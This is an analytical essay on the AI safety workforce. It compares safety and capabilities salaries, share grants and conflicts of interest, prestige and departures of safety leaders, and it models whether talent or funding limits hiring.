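Judging by job advertisements, safety and capabilities researchers at the same frontier company earn similar salaries. Pay differs more between these companies and the nonprofits, universities and government institutes where most safety researchers work. That difference mostly gives safety researchers a reason to do safety work for another employer, whereas a pay gap within a company would give them a reason to switch to capabilities work.

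### How to compare two jobs

A fair comparison uses jobs of the same seniority in the same city, advertised at about the same time. It also uses total compensation, which includes bonuses and shares. Companies usually grant shares that an employee earns over several years, often four. If *G* is the value of the grant on the day the company makes it and *v* is the number of years, then

yearly total compensation = salary + bonus + (1 − *d*) × *G* ÷ *v*.

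Here *d* is a discount for shares that the employee can't sell yet. Shares in a listed company such as Alphabet need little or no discount, because staff can sell them soon after receiving them. Shares in an unlisted company could lose much of their value before staff can sell them. No discount is obviously correct, so it is best to show the result for more than one.

Suppose a company offers a salary of $400,000 a year plus shares worth $1.2 million over four years, and a nonprofit offers $300,000 a year. The company pays 2.3 times as much per year if the shares are counted at full value, 1.8 times as much at half value, and 1.3 times as much at zero. Any later rise in the share price should be listed separately, because the company could not have promised it.

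Differences in seniority can easily look like a pay gap between safety and capabilities work. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a salary of $174,000 to $253,000 and a target bonus of 15%, while a senior staff post in safety at the company offers $262,000 to $365,000 and a target bonus of 25%. The senior staff post also pays more than Google DeepMind's *Staff Research Engineer and Scientist, Gemini Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), which lists a salary of $207,000 to $301,000, but this doesn't show that safety pays better, because the two posts are at different grades.

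Pay comparisons also depend on when the job ads were posted. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job in San Francisco was advertised at $350,000 to $500,000 in March 2026, compared with $315,000 to $340,000 in an earlier version of the ad. The top salary for its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job was $850,000 in June 2026, up from $560,000 in an earlier ad. Comparing an old safety ad with a new capabilities ad could therefore show a gap of about 50% in top salaries where none exists.

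### Safety and capabilities jobs at the same company

OpenAI has three comparable ads for safety jobs: *Researcher, Alignment*; *Researcher, Misalignment Research*; and *Researcher, Alignment Science*. It has five for capabilities jobs: *Researcher, Training*; *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*; *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*; *Researcher, Synthetic RL*; and *RE / RS*, on the Foundations team. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

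Anthropic's two safety ads can be compared with its ads for *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* and *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)*. The closest matches for Google DeepMind's safety job are two of its other jobs, *Post-training Agentic Research Scientist, DeepMind* (2026) and a research engineering job in pretraining.

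| Company | Field | Job | Salary, thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety | Alignment | 295–500 |
| OpenAI | Safety | Misalignment research, senior | 295–445 |
| OpenAI | Safety | Alignment science | 250–445 |
| OpenAI | Capabilities | Training | 300–600 |
| OpenAI | Capabilities | Post-training | 295–555 |
| OpenAI | Capabilities | Reinforcement learning and reasoning | 295–445 |
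| OpenAI | Capabilities | Synthetic reinforcement learning | 295–445 |
| OpenAI | Capabilities | Foundations, search | 445–555 |
| Anthropic | Safety | Alignment science | 350–500 |
| Anthropic | Safety | Interpretability | 350–850 |
| Anthropic | Capabilities | Production post-training | 350–500 |
| Anthropic | Capabilities | Pretraining scaling | 350–850 |
| Anthropic | Capabilities | Reinforcement learning | 500–850 |
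| Google DeepMind | Safety | AGI safety and alignment | 174–253 |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities | Post-training for agents | 174–252 |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities | Pretraining | 174–252 |

Google DeepMind's bands are the same to within $1,000, and the agent job has the same 15% target bonus as the safety job.

At OpenAI, the midpoints of the salary bands average $372,000 for safety and $423,000 for capabilities, which is 14% more. Without the Foundations job, for which OpenAI wants experience of leading teams, the difference is 9%. Eight ads are too few for a firm conclusion, and people are not necessarily hired at the midpoint. The text of the ad with the highest band is probably from 2024, because OpenAI still gives GPT-4o and o1-mini in it as recent examples of the Training team's work, but the salary may be newer.

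Anthropic's job ads support different conclusions about pay depending on which teams are compared. The lowest advertised salary for reinforcement learning equals the highest for alignment science, and the midpoint is 59% higher. But interpretability has the same band as pretraining, and alignment science has the same band as production post-training, which Anthropic advertised in the same month. Top salaries of $850,000 appear in copies of the ads from April 2026 onwards, so Anthropic may simply have raised its bands that spring. The two matched pairs are better evidence than the comparison with reinforcement learning, and they show no pay gap.

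None of these ads gives the size of the share grant. A company could pay both groups the same salary and give capabilities researchers twice as many shares. The evidence therefore shows a salary gap of between zero and about 15%, but the gap in total compensation is unknown. Someone could measure it by asking staff for the value of their first grant, their grade and their start date.

### Pay outside the companies

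Safety researchers outside companies rarely receive shares, and their salaries vary widely. The figures below for fellowships and for employers other than Anthropic are rounded and mostly describe 2025. The fellowship rows show stipends scaled to a full year.

| Employer or programme | Place | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, research posts | London | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Apollo Research, research posts | London | £100,000–£200,000 |
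| Anthropic, alignment science | London | £250,000–£270,000, plus shares |
| METR, research posts | Berkeley | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Universities, postdoctoral researchers | United States | $65,000–$100,000 |
| Universities, PhD students | United States | $40,000–$55,000 |
| MATS fellowship | Mostly Berkeley | $62,000–$65,000 |
| Anthropic's fellowship | Several cities | $200,000 |

The cleanest comparison is in London, where a government institute, a specialist safety organisation (Apollo) and a frontier company (Anthropic) all hire for similar work. Anthropic's lowest salary there is 1.7 times the institute's highest and 1.25 times Apollo's highest, excluding shares. The institute's staff also get a civil service pension, which narrows the gap somewhat. The employer contributes about 29% of basic pay, but basic pay excludes the allowance that makes up much of a senior researcher's package.

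Salary alone is a poor measure of pay. In the Bay Area, METR's salaries are well above the $174,000 to $253,000 that Google DeepMind offers for its safety job, but Google DeepMind could easily pay more once bonuses and shares are counted. METR also competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same people, which probably explains why it pays more than most nonprofits.

For other American charities, including Redwood Research and FAR.AI, the most reliable source is the annual tax return, Form 990, which lists what the organisation paid its directors and best-paid employees. The returns are a better guide than job ads to what people earned, but they appear a year or more late and leave out most junior staff.

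Fellowship stipends are hard to compare with annual salaries because they cover only part of a year. MATS has paid about $12,000 to $15,000 for ten to twelve weeks and also covers costs such as housing and compute. Anthropic's fellowship first paid $2,100 a week and later $3,850. A fellow at the higher rate earns more per week than most postdoctoral researchers, but only for a few months and with no promise of a job.

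The pay gap between sectors is much larger than the gap within companies. A senior researcher who moves from a frontier company to a nonprofit or government institute might lose a quarter to a half of their salary, and would usually give up shares as well. The salary cut could be even larger at a university.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's filing is the best public evidence on what a frontier company spends on staff. EconoTimes reports that the company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. To calculate the cost per person, we have to estimate the average number of employees over those six months. If Anthropic grew at a constant percentage rate from 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, it had about 2,500 at the start of 2026 and 4,100 at the end of June, with an average of about 3,300 over the period.

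$3.152 billion ÷ 3,300 ≈ $955,000 for half a year, or $1.9 million a year

If Anthropic instead added the same number of people every month, the average would be about 4,050 and the yearly cost $1.6 million.

Most of this cost is stock-based compensation. Personnel expenses rose by 486%, so they were about $540 million in the first half of 2025. EconoTimes adds that stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion and cash compensation by $510 million, so stock-based compensation in the first half of 2026 must have been at least $1.9 billion, or $1.15 million a year per employee. Cash compensation was between $510 million (if there was none a year earlier) and about $1.05 billion (if all of the earlier expense was cash), or between $310,000 and $640,000 a year per employee. This is roughly in line with the advertised research salaries.

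The $1.9 million is an average cost, and a typical employee could receive far less. If a tenth of the staff cost $10 million a year each, the other nine tenths would average about $1 million. The average covers everyone from executives to office staff and may include payroll taxes and benefits as well as pay.

A rising valuation makes the average still harder to interpret. Under American accounting rules, a company generally records a share grant at its value on the day of the grant and spreads that cost over the years in which the employee earns the shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. In November 2026 the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.02 trillion in its first public share sale, according to EconoTimes.

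Suppose one researcher received $400,000 of shares in March 2025 and another received $2 million of shares in mid-2026, both over four years. The first grant adds $100,000 a year to personnel expenses and the second adds $500,000. Yet at the price Anthropic was aiming for, the first researcher's shares would be worth several million dollars, probably more than the second's. The expense reflects what the grants were worth when the company made them, not what people have gained since or what a new recruit would be offered today.

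The expense in the filing covers the whole company, so it can't be used to compare safety and capabilities staff either. It does show that leaving out shares could miss more than half of what Anthropic spends on its people. Comparing a nonprofit's salaries only with Anthropic's advertised salaries will badly understate the gap.

### Offers to star researchers

In 2025 pay for a few capabilities researchers rose far above any of these bands. Meta was building a new laboratory, and in June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a small number of senior people had received offers on that scale.

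The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked on models that handle images as well as text, accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta made Andrew Tulloch, an engineer and co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Packages like these depend heavily on shares and on conditions such as staying for several years, so the reported totals are closer to maximums than to guaranteed pay.

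No published report seems to describe an offer of this size to someone whose main work is safety. The people named in the press mostly build models or the systems that train them, as one would expect if Meta was paying for a quick improvement in its models. The apparent lack of such offers to safety researchers is weak evidence about how the market values them in general, because almost no capabilities researchers received such offers either.

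Safety staff benefited indirectly. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special bonuses to researchers and engineers in several areas, including safety, after months of competition for its staff. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on dangerous capabilities, offering $555,000 plus shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that his company would not match Meta's offers to individual employees because that would be unfair to colleagues at the same level.

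The offers matter to nonprofits mainly because of their size. A package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year, about 70% of the AI Security Institute's yearly funding. That yearly amount would also pay for a raise of almost $100,000 for each of the roughly 630 FTEs at listed nonprofits, start-ups and university groups.

### How much pay moves people

Some experienced safety researchers have clearly accepted lower pay to work outside companies. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and went on to found METR, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the AI Security Institute. These cases don't show how many others the pay gap deters, because there is no public record of people turning down nonprofit jobs.

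Company-wide data also suggest that pay is only part of the explanation. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 64% at Meta, which soon afterwards made the largest offers. Anthropic's staff may have stayed for the mission, for the research or because they expected their shares to rise, but retention figures don't show which. Zeki's figures on where Google DeepMind's researchers go have the same limitation.

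Moves from nonprofits to companies are just as hard to interpret. Companies offer research compute and access to unreleased models as well as more money. A researcher who needs large experiments might move for the compute even if the salary were the same.

How the pay gap between sectors affects the balance between the two fields depends on where people go. When a safety researcher leaves METR for Anthropic's alignment team, the total number of safety researchers stays the same, but the nonprofit loses experience and the public may lose an outside check on the company. If the researcher joins a reinforcement learning team instead, one person moves from safety to capabilities. The pay gap encourages the first kind of move more directly, but it could also lead to the second, because someone already at a company can change teams without moving house or taking a pay cut.

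Nobody seems to have published a count of these moves. Someone could reasonably start with the staff pages of twenty safety organisations from the end of 2024, find out where each researcher works now, and sort the leavers into company safety teams, company capabilities teams, other safety organisations and everything else. This would take a few days and would show whether nonprofits are losing people mainly to safety work elsewhere or to capabilities work. To learn how much of this was due to pay, someone would have to ask both the people who moved and those who considered it but stayed.

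### Shares and independence

Owning shares in the company gives a safety researcher a conflict of interest that a high salary alone doesn't, because a finding that delays a release or leads to stricter regulation could lower the shares' value. Someone with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000 if bad news cut the price by 5%. Even for an honest researcher, this could affect which risks seem worth studying, or how much evidence seems enough to raise an alarm.

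Shares can also give a company direct power over people who leave. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, had refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the terms.

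Anthropic's own rules give some support to the worry. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect a majority of the board and is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". The company evidently thinks that people who oversee it should not have a financial stake in its success. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees, who have a large financial interest in the company, can together overrule the trust.

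Defenders of share grants reply that shares give employees a reason to prevent a disaster, because employees would also lose money if the company caused one. This is true for accidents that would damage the company. The reply is weaker for the catastrophic risks that safety researchers care about most, because most of the harm would fall on other people and a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth.

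Taking away a safety researcher's shares in their AI company would not make them independent, because the company would still control their salary, promotion, compute and permission to publish. Outside researchers have conflicts of interest too. Nonprofits depend on AI companies for access to models and on donors, some of whom made their money from AI companies. Outsiders also see less than employees do, and even METR's assessment of Anthropic depended on the company's permission.

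Employees can reduce the conflict by selling their shares once they are allowed to, or by giving them away. In an older version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* ad, Anthropic offered British staff a 3:1 match on donated shares, for up to half of their grant. Donors no longer gain personally from a high share price, but they still have a reason to want one because the charity receives more.

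The conflict of interest matters most where a conclusion depends on judgement. Other researchers can test a published method for detecting deception in a model, so the shares held by the team that developed it make little difference. But if the same team decides that an unreleased model is safe enough to deploy, outsiders may have no way to check. Such decisions need a reviewer who holds no shares in the company and doesn't rely on it for income. Companies could at least publish the shareholdings of the people who sign their safety assessments.

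## Comparing prestige and career prospects

Researchers also choose jobs for their peers' respect and for career prospects. Prestige has no single measure, but conferences, universities, companies and surveys all offer signs of it. The clearest gap between safety and capabilities is in influence inside companies. Most of the other evidence is either not yet available or consistent with safety simply being a young field.

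### Conferences and universities

Papers at leading conferences are the main credential for a young AI researcher. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). About 97% of the safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and the rest at three conferences on ethics and society. Safety researchers can therefore build a publication record at the same conferences as other AI researchers.

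Getting papers accepted may be harder in some parts of the field. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were about control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Reviewers may think less of these topics, but the people who study them also publish company reports and preprints, which Silva and Oduro excluded.

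Safety's share of accepted papers differs from its acceptance rate, which also depends on how many safety papers were submitted. If a conference accepts 25% of all submissions, and safety makes up 8% of submissions but 6.4% of accepted papers, the acceptance rate for safety is 25% × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 20%. Nobody seems to have published this comparison with real data. One of the ten conferences, ICLR, makes its rejected submissions public, so someone could run the same classifier on those.

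Safety papers have won top awards at machine learning conferences. ICML gave one of its best paper awards in 2024 to a study of whether debates between models help a less informed judge find the correct answer. ICLR gave an outstanding paper award in 2025 to a study of why safety training is easy to undo. Each conference gives only a handful of these awards a year, too few to show whether safety papers win more or less than their share.

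Citation counts could understate or overstate the prestige of safety research. Older fields have had longer to collect citations, but in a fast-growing field many new papers cite a small number of earlier ones, which raises the counts of those earlier papers. There were 580 safety papers in 2024 and more than twice as many in 2025. A fair comparison would match safety papers with papers from the same conference and year on topics that grew about as fast.

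*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. The paper compares those two communities with each other, so this result is not evidence that capabilities researchers avoid working with safety researchers.

No one seems to have counted the faculty posts or PhD places in AI safety. A low number of faculty posts would be hard to interpret anyway, because a PhD often takes five years or more and is often followed by a few years of postdoctoral research. Someone who started a PhD in 2024, when safety papers were multiplying, might not apply for faculty jobs until about 2030. If safety still had 6% of the papers by then but only 1% of new faculty posts, that would be good evidence of a gap in career prospects. For now, the share of new PhD students who choose safety would be more informative than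 the number of professors.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, 3% of respondents named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control.

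O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. But the low figures are weak evidence about the standing of safety research, because respondents had to pick one worry, and a problem can be worth studying even if it is nobody's main worry. The most common answer, malicious use, got only 11%, while bias and privacy, both established research subjects, got 4.5% and 4%.

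Other surveys suggest that most AI researchers accept the aims of safety research. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 77% considered designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit a higher priority than directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a survey of 111 experts, in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources.

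The study behind those figures, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. Either way, safety researchers, like people in most new fields, are at a disadvantage because it is hard to become well known among colleagues who don't know the basic terms of their subject.

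More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is a much stronger position than agreeing that risks deserve attention. But it is an opinion about policy, and someone can hold it while thinking that current safety research is poor.

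The older surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, show support for safety research growing over a longer period. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 69% of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. If the framing stayed the same across surveys, his objection casts more doubt on the level of support than on the increase.

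None of these surveys covered how researchers regard a colleague who works on safety, or whether they would advise a good student to work on it. Someone could test this by sending professors pairs of invented CVs that differ only in research topic and asking whom they would hire.

### Safety teams inside companies

Most of the public evidence about rank and influence comes from OpenAI. Its Superalignment team ranked about as high as a research team can, because Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, was one of its two leaders. He and the other leader, Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", while OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group into its wider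 research.

More safety researchers left over the following months. Fortune (2024) named eight, including another co-founder, John Schulman. In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. He also argued that companies cut corners on safety partly because it is hard to verify what their competitors are doing, according to Fortune (2024).

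Kahn reported that OpenAI refused the Superalignment team compute it had promised, even though the chief scientist was one of the team's leaders. This is evidence that the team lacked influence, which the small size of the field doesn't explain. The team's dissolution is weaker evidence of low standing, because companies reorganise all the time.

OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is weaker evidence. The company had set up the team in September 2024 and moved its members to other teams when it closed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said that the team had a supporting role and its members would do similar work elsewhere. Much of the team's work was explaining the company's mission to staff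 and the public, so closing it had little direct effect on technical safety research.

Achiam left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarizes a Wired report, he told staff that no single incident led to his decision and planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major companies.

Other people in safety and ethics roles left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. But OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's second-in-command. Fortune (2026) adds the leaders of OpenAI's video app and science division, who had announced their departures in April. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,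 described the changes as a shift in the company's focus, and one of Axios' sources called them an overdue clearing of weak leaders.

Four well-known safety and ethics leaders left in one summer, which looks like a high rate. But showing that safety leaders leave more often than others requires dividing each group's departures at a given rank by the number of people it has at that rank.

Reports of dissolved teams can also be wrong. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denied this, and Engadget corrected its own article in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The team still existed but no longer had its own head, and the leaders of its areas reported to the head of safety. OpenAI had advertised for a head of preparedness only eight months earlier, so it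 still lost one senior safety post.

Anthropic has lost safety leaders too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and resigned in February 2026. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) quotes his warning that the danger came not just from AI but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". That passage is about the state of the world rather than how Anthropic treated his team, though commentators took his resignation as a sign that the company was compromising on safety.

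### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read resignation came from the capabilities side. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He had spent three years at the two companies and thought both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He also wrote that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

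Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Some sceptics think such warnings help companies by making their products seem all-powerful, but Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt.

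Anthropic did not immediately answer Huamani's request for comment. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Coxon's case shows that worries about safety can lead a capabilities researcher to quit, even shortly before receiving shares. It doesn't show how often this happens. It is also poor evidence about the prestige of safety jobs, because he was criticising the companies' priorities and had not held a safety job at Anthropic when he left.

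### Signs that safety work attracts people

Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, which probably helps it recruit, but no company seems to publish how many recruits joined for that reason.

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. This shows that many people want to do safety research, but it doesn't make a fellowship as prestigious as a selective university. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded routes into AI and AI safety research, and notes that most don't require a PhD or earlier machine learning publications. Open entry rules bring in more applicants, and one person can apply to several programmes. For someone without the usual credentials, safety may offer better career prospects than capabilities research, at least at the start.

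Some of the best-known scientists in AI have also turned to AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Bengio now leads the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries support. Their involvement makes it easier for a professor to defend safety as a serious subject. But both men became famous for making neural networks work, so their careers don't show that a young researcher can reach the same standing through safety research.

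AI safety drew a lot of public attention in 2026. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) noted that demonstrators marched through San Francisco in July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". By October, political groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This attention may bring in recruits and donors, but a hiring committee could still prefer the candidate who trained a better model.

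### Who has standing within the safety field

People who write about hiring in AI safety say researchers have more prestige in the field than founders, managers and operations staff (who handle contracts, recruitment, finance and events). There seems to be no survey of this, so the evidence is mostly personal experience. The claim is plausible because most routes into the field train and select researchers, and research usually pays better than operations or field-building.

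The founder of a safety nonprofit takes on more risk and responsibility than its researchers, often without the extra money and status that make people compete to lead most companies and political parties. Someone who could do research or run an organisation therefore has a reason to choose research. Operations staff would usually gain pay and status by moving into leadership, but the field has fewer of them.

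Prestige and career prospects affect who applies for which job. Many students who run university safety groups have experience useful for field-building, but most want to become researchers. Posts for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants and still be hard to fill, because few applicants have both professional experience and knowledge of the field. When nobody suitable applies to lead an organisation, one of its researchers may take over out of duty. The post then looks filled from outside, but the organisation has lost a researcher and may have a mediocre manager.

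New organisations have a related problem, because funders and incubators (programmes that help people start organisations) want founders with credibility in the field, which people usually earn through research. A good manager from another industry may therefore never be considered. Lower pay and the need to know the field would also put off some applicants, even if every job had equal prestige. Researchers could separate these causes by advertising the same management job at two salaries and asking suitable people who didn't apply why not.

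Researchers also disagree about which research the field rewards. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) argued that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious projects, and that people who take such risks and fail get little recognition. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that he couldn't judge this without knowing which projects Braun meant. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because it took people away from better work.

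Interpretability is also the largest safety topic at the main conferences, so work that builds a good academic record may not impress the people who hire at safety organisations. A newcomer who wants to keep both careers open has a reason to choose topics that academics and these employers both value, even if neither group thinks those topics matter most.

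## How to tell whether talent or money is the tighter limit

Donors who think safety research lacks people tend to fund training, and those who think it lacks money tend to fund jobs. To choose between the two, they need to know the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise output most if there were a little more of it. A practical test is to compare the gain from one more qualified researcher with the gain from extra money equal to that researcher's pay. In this debate, "talent" means people who could do a particular job well, not gifted people in general.

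### A simple hiring model

An organisation with a yearly budget *B* that pays each researcher *w* can afford *B* ÷ *w* researchers. If *N*(*w*) qualified people would take the job at that pay, then

researchers hired = the smaller of *B* ÷ *w* and *N*(*w*).

Suppose an organisation has an annual budget of $10 million and each researcher costs $250,000 a year. The budget would pay for 40 researchers, but if there are only 25 qualified candidates, the organisation hires 25 and has $3.75 million left over. Talent is the tighter limit in this case, because another qualified candidate would add a researcher and another $1 million, at that pay, would not.

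Now suppose the organisation can raise pay, everyone gets the same amount, and each extra $10,000 a year attracts one more qualified candidate.

| Pay | Researchers it can afford | Qualified candidates | Hired | Unspent | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 40 | 25 | 25 | $3.75 million | Talent |
| $300,000 | 33 | 30 | 30 | $1 million | Talent |
| $320,000 | 31 | 32 | 31 | $80,000 | Money, just |
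| $400,000 | 25 | 40 | 25 | $0 | Money |

At $400,000 the organisation hires 25 people, the same number as at $250,000, but it turns away 15 qualified candidates for lack of money. The budget and the pool of researchers are the same in every row, so a claim that talent is short means little without a stated level of pay.

Raising pay to attract more people is expensive because existing staff get the raise too. Going from 25 researchers to 31 this way costs an extra $3.67 million, or about $610,000 for each new person. In a smaller example from 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, an organisation with 10 staff raises all salaries by 10% to attract one more person, so that person costs about double the old salary.

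How well higher pay attracts candidates depends on the elasticity of labour supply, *ε*, the percentage rise in willing candidates when pay goes up by 1%. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in a guide to research on employers' power over wages, link it to how hard it is to find another job, how much workers' tastes in employers differ, and how few employers there are. Safety research has few employers, and many candidates care a lot about which one they work for, so the elasticity could well be low, but nobody seems to have measured it.

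The closest thing to an estimate is one manager's guess in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), a survey of organisations in effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. The manager thought that raising salaries by 50% might bring in 10% more recruits, an elasticity of about 0.2. Total costs would rise by about 30%, because existing staff would probably get the raise too.

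The next table shows the result for the same organisation at three elasticities, if it sets pay so that it spends exactly its $10 million. The last two columns show how many researchers it would gain from one more candidate and from extra money equal to one salary.

| *ε* | Pay | Researchers hired | Gain from one more candidate | Gain from one more salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $370,000 | 27.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
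| 1 | $316,000 | 31.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | $281,000 | 35.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

An extra candidate adds 1 ÷ (1 + *ε*) of a researcher. This is less than one because the organisation has to cut everyone's pay slightly to afford the newcomer, and so loses some of the others. Extra money equal to one salary adds *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*) of a researcher. So for an organisation that already pays as much as it can, talent is the tighter limit if *ε* is below 1, and money is tighter if *ε* is above 1. This assumes that all candidates are equally good and that the organisation can cut pay as well as raise it, which it rarely can for existing staff.

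### How the dispute developed

In the early 2010s many people in effective altruism planned to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job and donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that too many were doing so. It called a cause talent-constrained if a paid worker with the right skills would bring much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary.

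AI safety was one of its examples. Research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and the foundation Open Philanthropy added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. The Open Philanthropy figure is the best of this evidence because the foundation had to decide which proposals deserved money, but it covers only people who had applied at that time.

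80,000 Hours expected higher salaries to do little, because the skills take years to learn and few people were interested. It added that donors can't easily check whether a researcher is making progress on a vague problem. They may therefore want to hire only people who care about AI risk, and higher pay doesn't produce more of those people, at least not quickly. These are arguments for a low *ε* in the model.

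80,000 Hours then began surveying organisations directly. Its first survey, *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), covered 16 of them. In the next two, it asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would need today to make up for that person being unable to work for anyone for three years. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) gives the results of both later surveys.

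| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median for a senior hire | $1 million | $3 million |
| Median for a junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average shortage of talent, 0 to 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average shortage of funding, 0 to 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These sums are weak evidence that talent is scarce in AI safety, although they are many times the salaries involved and people in the movement widely took them as proof of scarcity. Only five of the 37 participants in 2018 came from AI companies or groups working mainly on AI. Most leaders probably answered quickly, and the middle 80% of answers for a senior hire ran from $380,000 to $20 million. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to change their views much because of these figures.

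A high answer to the question can mean either that the hire is worth a lot or that more money is worth little to the organisation answering. An organisation with $3.75 million that it can't spend gains nothing from another donation, so no sum would make up for losing even a fairly unproductive researcher.

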